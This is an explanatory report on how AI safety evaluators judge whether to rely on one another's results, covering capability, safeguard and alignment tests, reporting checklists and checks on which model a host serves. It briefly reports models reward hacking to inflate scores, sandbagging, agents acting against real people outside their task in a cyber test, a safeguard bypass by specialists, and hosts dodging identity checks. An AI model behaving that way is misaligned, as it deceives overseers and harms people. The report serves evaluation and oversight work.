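# When one evaluator can rely on another's safety results for an AI model

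## What a safety evaluation produces and who relies on it

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could or would cause serious harm. Testers may check whether it can carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive the people who supervise it. AI developers, government institutes and a few independent groups run these tests. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, what protections to put around it, and how banks, ministries and other organisations should prepare for it.

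Most of the people who make those decisions did not run the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a way to verify developers' safety claims, and argues that public information rarely has enough detail for this. In this report, the issuing evaluator is the institution that ran the test and reports the result, and the relying evaluator is the institution that must decide whether to use that result without repeating the test. Even a bank regulator that has never tested a model is a relying evaluator when it acts on another institution's score.

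### From a model to a score

In a hypothetical evaluation, an institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a small company's network without human help. Its engineers simulate such a network with a dozen virtual computers that have no internet connection, and hide a random string of characters on the payroll server. The model starts with control of the receptionist's computer and succeeds if it returns the string. Security specialists call the string a flag and this kind of exercise a capture-the-flag task.

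Before running anything, the institute writes down what the task is meant to measure. In this case, it is the ability to move through a small, undefended network, starting from one captured machine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, puts this step early in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside testers. Fixing a precise definition in advance limits what anyone may later claim from the score.

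A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot log in to anything. The harness is the software around the model that lets it act during a test, made up of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. In the payroll task, the harness sends the model its instructions, picks the command out of the model's reply, runs it on the receptionist's computer and sends back the output. This loop may repeat thousands of times. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may finish a long task in a harness that keeps track of earlier work and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

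The institute also sets a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write before the run stops. It might allow ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. Its staff then spend some days on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They reword the instructions and adjust the tools using unscored practice networks, because tuning on the scored task would inflate the result. After a few small trial runs to check that the setup works, they start the full run.

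Each attempt produces a log, also called a transcript, of every instruction, command and reply in order. The International Network wants evaluators to keep the full logs and record with them the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Without that record, nobody can later say what the institute tested.

A short program scores the payroll task by comparing the model's answer with the hidden string. (When answers are essays or plans, evaluators often use a second language model to grade them with a marking scheme written by experts, and check a sample of its marks against human ones.) The program reports five successes in ten attempts. Someone then reads the logs and finds that in one of the successful attempts, the model never touched the payroll server. It found a copy of the string that an engineer had left in a setup file. The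 institute strikes out that success, which reduces the result to four in ten.

The evaluator still has to choose which success rate to report. The average is 40% per attempt. But an attacker who can try five times needs only one success, and if the attempts are independent and each has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Both figures come from the same logs, and if a report gives one without saying which it is, readers may mistake it for the other.

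The conclusion comes last. It goes beyond the score and needs its own argument. The UK's AI Security Institute published an example in April 2026, after testing Mythos Preview, then a new model from Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

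### Three kinds of evaluation

The payroll task is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. If the model refuses to attack the network, testers can't tell whether it could have. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models both with and without safeguards.

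With the protections turned back on, the same imitation company can be used for a safeguard evaluation, which tests how well refusals, filters and monitors hold up against misuse. The institute hires a skilled person to play a criminal customer and measures whether that person can persuade or trick the product into carrying out the attack, and how much effort this takes.

An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives, sabotages or helps with misuse. For this, the institute would drop the instruction to attack. It might give the model a job on the receptionist's computer, such as updating the holiday calendar, and leave the payroll password in a nearby file. It would then count how often the model opens the payroll server without being asked.

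None of these results can stand in for another. The same model might capture the flag on every attempt when told to, refuse every customer who asks for the same thing, and leave the password alone when nobody mentions it. Testing guidance is also uneven. The International Network's 2026 document leaves out tests of safeguards and tendencies. OpenAI's playbook covers safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. An evaluator relying on another's results therefore has more shared practice for checking a capability result than for checking an alignment result.

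### Who issues results

Developers test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a usual process with two stages. Internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it has, they assess whether the protections are sufficient. The Forum says outside testers complement this work rather than replace it.

Two government bodies issue many of the outside results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models since late 2023, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST has since renamed it, and its current name is in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing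 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads unclassified tests of capabilities relevant to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, and also assesses foreign models. NIST lists China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models the centre tested in 2026.

Among the independent groups, METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. Apollo Research looks for deception and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Irregular, a security company, tests models' ability to attack computer systems. The Decoder reports that Irregular and another firm, Crystal Peak Security, also helped make the advanced tasks in UK AISI's suite of 95 capture-the-flag exercises. So the institution named on a result may not have written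 the test.

### Who relies on them

Regulators are the clearest example of who relies on safety evaluations. In a 2026 letter to the British MP Meg Hillier, the governor of the Bank of England wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 had shown a step change in cyber capability, citing UK AISI's April evaluation. Regulators also pass such judgements on to firms. In May 2026 the FCA, which regulates financial conduct in the UK, joined the Bank and the Treasury in warning that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work. A bank that raises its security budget after reading the governor's letter is relying on a test that UK AISI ran and the Bank of England reported.

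Institutes also rely on one another. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by 27 July, which would let anyone download it. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's cyber capabilities and issued NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) under both names, so each institute vouched for work done partly by the other.

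Developers use outside evaluators' results as evidence about their own products. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cites Apollo's test for sandbagging and an attack by UK AISI specialists that got past the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI has also used outside assessments when deciding whether to release earlier models.

Buyers are the least able to run their own tests. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes an agreement under which CAISI supports the platform's evaluation needs. The GSA says the aim is clearer and more consistent testing before agencies use a system. An agency that chooses a model through USAi does not need to build its own test laboratory first.

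The same organization can be an issuing evaluator in one case and a relying evaluator in another. UK AISI is the issuing evaluator when the Bank of England cites it, and a relying evaluator when it puts its name to the part of a joint test that CAISI ran. Some groups do useful work with hardly any testing of their own. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence to judge Anthropic's claims.

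### Why the relying evaluator seldom repeats the test

Cost is one reason the Bank of England, or anyone else, does not run the test again. Ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens for one model on one simulated network, and someone must also be paid to read the logs.

Evaluators are often shorter of time than of money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, gives one to two weeks for automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest work with human experts. Testing before release has to fit into whatever window the developer offers, if it offers one. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. A second institution that arrives after the window closes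 may be able to test only the public product, with its safeguards on. Replicating a result requires a nearly identical version of the model, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes is often hard to get.

If the institute published its imitation company, anyone could rerun the payroll test, but the solution could also end up in the next model's training data, and the test would stop measuring anything. Evaluators therefore keep good tasks private, which also prevents other institutions from checking them. NIST does the same in a voluntary programme that began with image analysis. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme tests models on blind data that developers are not meant to train on.

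Few people can run these tests well, because they require specialists in both AI and the danger being tested, and some tests are unsafe for unprepared evaluators to run. Even the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts how AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, outside their task, during a cyber evaluation. The institute tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and revised the tests before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

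Outsiders can also check a test without repeating it. OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a malicious user retrained them, and judged that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. OpenAI says it instead gave outside assessors the test outputs and details of the method over several weeks, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Reviewers can find a badly designed test this way, but unless they see the logs, they will miss a fault that appears only when the code runs, such as a setup file that contains the answer.

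### Repeating, reproducing and relying

Suppose the institute publishes its result of four in ten, and a reader asks whether it is reliable. The reader could be asking whether the institute would get the same result again, whether another institution would get it, or whether it supports the decision that the other institution has to make.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one institution repeats its own test under unchanged conditions. It is never perfect for language models, because their output varies from run to run even at settings meant to remove chance. A small number of attempts adds to the problem. If a model's true success rate were 40%, about one in three reruns of ten attempts would produce two or fewer successes, or six or more. Good repeatability alone is also weak evidence that a score is right, because a test with the answer left in a file can give the same wrong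 score every time.

Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different institutions test the same thing. The second institution builds its own harness or sets up the first one's from the written description, so differences that nobody recorded begin to affect the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication often reveals coding errors in the original test or a sensitivity to small wording changes that the first team never explored. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent methods for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

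Even if two evaluators get the same result, it may not support a particular decision, and more testing of the same kind may not settle whether it does. For example, two institutes might both find that a model succeeds in four in ten attempts at the payroll task. Their agreement does not help a bank with a staffed security centre and alarms on every server judge whether the model could break into its systems, because neither institute tested a defended network. The result is much more useful to a ministry deciding whether to warn small firms with poor security. The ministry hardly needs the exact rate, since one genuine success shows that the attack is possible.

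A score of zero would be far less useful to the same ministry. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and a better harness or a larger budget might have raised its success rate. A relying evaluator therefore needs much less evidence to issue a warning based on a success than to offer reassurance based on a failure.

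## Matching the result to the decision it must support

Before looking at anyone's method, the relying evaluator should write down the claim its decision requires beside the claim the result supports.

Suppose a health ministry is considering postponing a security upgrade to its hospital networks by a year. It needs to know that nobody will be able to use a new AI model to take over a hospital network in the next twelve months. An institute has tested the model, but it can claim only that the model failed to take over one simulated company network in ten attempts, using one harness and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

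Comparing the two claims makes the gaps easier to spot. Hospital networks may be easier to break into than the simulated one. Attackers may also have better tools than the institute's engineers, and a year gives them time to improve.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, require something similar from authors. Each paper would include a claim inventory listing every safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and the remaining uncertainty. The proposal also separates descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative claims, such as that a model is safe enough to release. A relying evaluator can accept a developer's score but reject its conclusion that the model is safe enough, because that conclusion depends on how much harm the developer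 is willing to risk.

### Capability, comparison and safeguard claims

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI sorts the claims that outside testers make into three types, and each needs a different test setup.

A capability claim is that a model can complete a certain type of task when testers do their best to help it. Testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and explain why their setup fairly represents what that user would have. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of a long session as it grows. Testing without compaction would have understated the model's capability.

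A comparison claim is that one model outperforms another. To support it, testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run every model in the same harness or small set of harnesses. METR does this when it estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. When it moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models so that their scores stayed comparable. However, a shared harness may lack something a model needs, so a comparison can rank two models correctly but understate what both can do.

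A safeguard claim is that a product's protections hold up against a particular kind of attacker. Testers should try the strongest attack that such an attacker could manage with a stated amount of effort, and report which protections they faced. When UK AISI's specialists got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that reapplied their trick at every turn. A test with simple typed prompts could only have supported a claim about less skilled attackers. A test can also overstate the danger if the testers have far more time and money than real attackers.

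OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, and it asks them to include at least one baseline run in Codex when they measure its models' capabilities. The three types of result (capability, safeguard and comparison) are useful even to someone who ignores that request. If criminals can only reach the model through the developer's product, the health ministry can use both capability and safeguard results. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the ministry has to rely on the capability result. A comparison with an older model would help only if the ministry already knew what harm criminals could do to a hospital with that model.

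### What a model did and what it cannot do

As with the payroll task, one genuine success is enough to show that a model can take over the simulated network. A competent reader can check the success in the log, so it hardly matters who ran the test. The quality of the harness hardly matters either, because a better one would only have made success more likely.

To show that the model cannot take over the network, the institute would have to rule out every way of using the model, but testers can try only a few. The model may have failed because an instruction was unclear, a tool was missing or the budget ran out. It may also have refused or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI wants testers to call the score a lower bound if performance is still improving as the budget grows.

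More attempts put a tighter limit on a model's success rate, but only for the harness, prompts and budget that the institute used. If the model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If it fails 300 attempts in a row, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1%. With a better harness, the success rate could still be higher than that.

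False positives can make a model look more capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first-pass scores suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model earned the score through a shortcut. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Anyone who relied on the unchecked scores would have used an estimate more than twice as high.

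Some false positives are also hard to see in a log. If the solution was in the model's training data, the log may show a quick, clean attack that the model could not repeat on an unfamiliar network. A single log also cannot establish an average. A reader who accepts METR's figure of 6 hours also accepts METR's judgement about which runs to disqualify.

A false report that a model succeeded at a task is usually easier to catch than a false report that it failed. A reviewer can check a reported success by reading a finite record and asking for another run on a newly built network, but checking a reported failure requires thinking of things the tester never tried. A health ministry could therefore accept "the model took over this network once" from almost any institute that shares its logs, but it should require much stronger evidence for "the model cannot take over networks like yours".

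### When a sound result answers a different question

Two evaluators can both measure a model properly and still reach different conclusions because they test different things. OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires them to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

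Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been too easy to separate the two models. The two versions also had slightly different questions. An evaluator relying on OpenAI's result would have found no sign that o3 was more capable in virology.

One institution's safety results may not support another's decision if the two use different thresholds. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. An institution whose threshold is matching human experts could not use that comparison. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Their comparison is also imperfect, because the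 experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

Legal thresholds differ too. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, while California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU threshold but below California's, so "below the regulatory threshold" means little unless the developer names the regulator. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the threshold. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the US government had completed a framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its metrics.

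Institutions may also have different threat models. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what they would need. For instance, a public health agency might worry that a beginner could get further towards a biological weapon with an AI model than with a search engine. A model's own exam score doesn't answer that. The agency needs an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. Guidance on such studies is still at an early stage: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

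*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether protections against biological misuse work, or to compare them across models. Without a common pass mark for safeguards, two agencies worried about the same attacker could read the same result and disagree about whether the product passed.

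### What a usable report contains

A relying evaluator can only find these mismatches if the issuing evaluator discloses enough. Several groups have tried to define how much that is.

The most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives developers a checklist for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The checklist includes items such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the human scores used for comparison. It also covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. These last two items are especially helpful to an evaluator relying on the results, who can see the developer's cut-off and apply a different one.

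NIST published its broader guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026, and the International Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) writes that evaluators should record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective as well as accuracy. Reliability matters more to a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant that has to work every day than to a ministry worried about a single successful attack.

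*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), has the widest scope. It is meant for evaluators of every kind and lists the minimum they should share: the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also shows why a score alone is not enough. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

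None of these lists is sufficient alone. The STREAM checklist has no item for conflicts of interest or for checks that the model did not cheat. OpenAI asks for checks for cheating and for the full budget, including the number of attempts and the cost. Together, the proposals give an evaluator relying on another's results a reasonable list of things to look for.

| What the report should contain | What the reader cannot judge without it |
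|---|---|
| The claim and its intended use | Whether the test bears on the decision |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether a different threshold would give a different answer |
| Model version, settings and active safeguards | Whether the tested system is the one that matters |
| Harness, prompts and budget | How much a failure means |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Whether a difference is due to chance |
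| Checks for cheating, contamination and refusals | Whether the successes and failures are genuine |
| The evaluator's ties to the developer | How much independent evidence to seek |

A report can include all of this and still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation itself.

Few reports come close to meeting the STREAM reporting standard. Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied its 23 criteria to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met 8 of the criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7, even partly. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

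Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report reached 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19. The sample is small and now old, and the researchers thought reporting was improving. But they picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report at the time was probably worse.

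*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found similar gaps in about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks that were mostly not specific to safety. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. The audit's software gathers this information from existing databases, so it may miss settings described elsewhere. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so a relying evaluator will seldom have another party's published score to compare with the first.

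### Working without the withheld details

Some of the gaps are deliberate and justified. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous technical content, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Under its approach, the public might get a summary, while governments and other trusted institutions get sensitive details under controls, and the developer gets what it needs to fix the problem. A relying evaluator that finds a gap in a public report should therefore ask whether it qualifies for a fuller version.

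If the issuing evaluator doesn't share its tasks, it can still describe how it built and validated them, and provide an invented example of similar difficulty. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one real question with the most sensitive parts removed, since this carries little risk of contamination. From one example, a health ministry could tell whether a "network attack" task involves planning an intrusion or only recalling facts about one.

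Some evaluators withhold details even from the developer. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and bars them from training on its tests. It also publishes its own statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections. Readers who can't see SecureBio's questions can at least use these to check whether the developer has quoted the findings fairly.

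Under STREAM, a developer that omits sensitive details from its report can also show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. An evaluator relying on the report then has to trust the reviewer as well as the tester. A statement that the evaluation was "sound" adds little unless the reviewer explains what it saw.

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that authors weaken a claim if nobody outside can inspect the evidence for it. Authors could still mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. This rule is sensible for reassurance but may be too strict for warnings. For example, a ministry might reasonably act on a secret test by telling hospitals to check their backups, because a false alarm would do little harm.

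### Deciding whether to repeat the test

How much a mistake would cost also determines whether the relying evaluator should run the test again. Repeating it is worthwhile when

(*p*<sub>rely</sub> − *p*<sub>repeat</sub>) × *L* > *C*

where *p*<sub>rely</sub> is the chance of a wrong decision if the institution relies on the existing result, *p*<sub>repeat</sub> is the chance if it repeats the test first, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *C* is the cost of repeating, including any delay.

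Suppose, using invented numbers, that the health ministry estimates an 8% chance that postponing its upgrade is a mistake if it relies on the institute's report, and a 3% chance if it runs its own test. A mistake would cost £20 million. Repeating the test is worth the money because it lowers the expected loss by 0.05 × £20 million, or £1 million, and costs £400,000.

The ministry could also pay an expert £50,000 to read the institute's logs, which it thinks would cut the chance of a mistake to 4%.

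| Option | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the report | 8% | £1,600,000 | £0 | £1,600,000 |
| Read the logs | 4% | £800,000 | £50,000 | £850,000 |
| Repeat the test | 3% | £600,000 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |

Reading the logs is the cheapest option overall. After the expert has read them, a new test would lower the chance of a mistake by only one more percentage point. That reduction is worth £200,000, which is less than the test costs. An institute that shares its logs can therefore save other institutions the cost of repeating its work.

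The answer changes if the ministry is only deciding whether to send hospitals a warning based on a reported success. If a mistaken warning would waste £500,000 of staff time, a repeat test would save only £25,000 at the same error rates, so the ministry should send the warning without one.

The error rates are the weak point of the calculation because nobody can measure them directly. The ministry can instead start by working out how much a new test would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to justify its cost. If the test costs £400,000 and the possible loss is £20 million, it pays for itself only if it lowers that chance by more than two percentage points. The ministry then has to judge whether its test would do that. If it copied the institute's harness and tasks, it would probably repeat the institute's oversights, and the chance of a mistake might only fall from 8% to 7%. A different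 harness, or a simulation of a real hospital network, would be more likely to achieve the required reduction.

The ministry can also choose an action that does not depend on the disputed claim about what the model cannot do. If keeping the upgrade on schedule costs £500,000 more than postponing it, that is cheaper than every option in the table.

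## Establishing that both evaluators tested the same system

An evaluator relying on another's result has to check that the result describes the system it needs to assess. The model's name is not enough to establish this. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 as several models, and METR's report on GPT-5 did not specify which one METR had tested. Lucas Sato of METR later told a reader that it was gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that the report should have included this.

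### What has to match

Two systems with the same model name can differ in checkpoint, reasoning setting, system prompt, tools, safeguards, context length, numerical precision, hosting provider and date.

For a capability result, the most important details to match are usually the checkpoint, the reasoning setting, the tools and the context length. The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and the International Network notes that a higher setting generally improves performance. Context length is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. In an attack that takes thousands of commands, a model with a short context may lose access to a password it found earlier.

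Safeguards can distort a capability result too. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests but scored higher than a newer model on the questions they answered. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When an evaluator has more than one version, its report has to state which version produced each number.

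An alignment result depends most on the checkpoint, the system prompt and the tools. The system prompt is the standing instructions an operator gives the model before the user's first message. For example, a model told to stay within its assigned task may avoid a payroll server unrelated to that task, and a model that can't open files can't misuse a password stored in one.

For a safeguard result, the filters, the system prompt and the test date matter at least as much as the weights, because an operator can change a model's protections overnight without retraining it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

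### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got its April result for Mythos Preview from the first checkpoint it tested, which completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The same checkpoint could not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network.

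The institute then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

Chance could explain the rise from three to six, but it matters less for "Cooling Tower", where one success was enough to overturn the first result. A water regulator reassured by that result would have relied on a finding that no longer held for a model of the same name. A regulator that had warned small firms after the first test would have had no reason to withdraw the warning.

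The checkpoint also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, matching the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview and trailing the second. The institute's two posts distinguish the checkpoints only by their order, so a bank with access to Mythos Preview cannot tell from the posts which checkpoint it is using.

### How hosting changes a model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can serve them under the model's name. To save money, the company may quantise the weights, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. It may also shorten the context window, add its own system prompt or change how randomly the model picks each word. Some differences are accidental, for example a bug in the serving software or an error in the template that formats conversations for the model. The user still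 sees the expected name and fluent text.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of the Llama weights Meta had published. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, differed by up to 9.5 points. A difference that large could change the conclusion of a capability evaluation.

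Endpoints also change over time. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 of them every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with published weights. They could not confirm what had happened. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others declined to give details. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate were steady, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing within six months of a test, but the rate varied a lot between providers.

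The differences can be much larger with unofficial resellers, which some researchers use because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested three closely. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official interface and about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official value and sometimes higher, in some cases nearly double. A relying evaluator should therefore ask which company served the model, and treat a model from an undocumented reseller as a different system unless there is evidence that it is the same.

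Even the developer's own service can go wrong. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. During the worst hour, on 31 August, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. An institute that tested Sonnet 4 that day would have recorded the right name, provider and settings, but some of its results would have come from a faulty system. This is a good reason to record the date of every run.

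Evaluators who download the same weights and run them on their own machines, without a provider, can still end up testing different systems if they choose different inference engines, the software that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five engines while holding the rest of the setup fixed. A follow-up, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), cites that work as evidence that the choice of engine is an important and under-reported source of differences in scores.

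The International Network recommends first trying a few practice tasks and comparing the scores with published ones. CAISI made a similar check when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. This kind of check is good at detecting a badly broken server but poor at detecting a subtle change. For example, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at its original precision and 77.8% after quantisation to 8 bits.

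### Testing which model an interface serves

Statistical tests can detect smaller differences. Gao and colleagues collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy of the weights, and compare the answers position by position. The interface fails the test if answers from different sets differ more than answers within the same set, by more than chance would explain.

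They tried this with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and a false alarm rate of 5%. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77% against changes such as quantisation. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Suppose that one in ten hosts has altered its model. With these error rates, an interface that fails the test has about a 63% chance of serving an altered model, and one that passes has about a 3% chance.

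A host that wants to avoid detection can succeed more often than those figures suggest. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit version into answers from the original. When only a fifth came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest host. They also point out that a dishonest host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model what it is does not help much either, because the host can use a system prompt to tell it to give another model's name.

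Honest hosts use different settings, so a test that expects one exact setup may wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by finding the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

When a host replaced 10% of answers, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, using 200 requests. But in one setting it never detected an older Qwen model replacing a newer one of the same size. *API-TAIL* also adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest variation, and the adjusted test never detected a 10% substitution in the short-answer experiments used for the comparison.

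A checker with the weights gets much stronger evidence if it also controls the random seed, the starting number that fixes the model's otherwise random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed to predict each token the host should produce. More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the host is honest, and the method can distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

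These methods all need a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control sampling or access internal logs.

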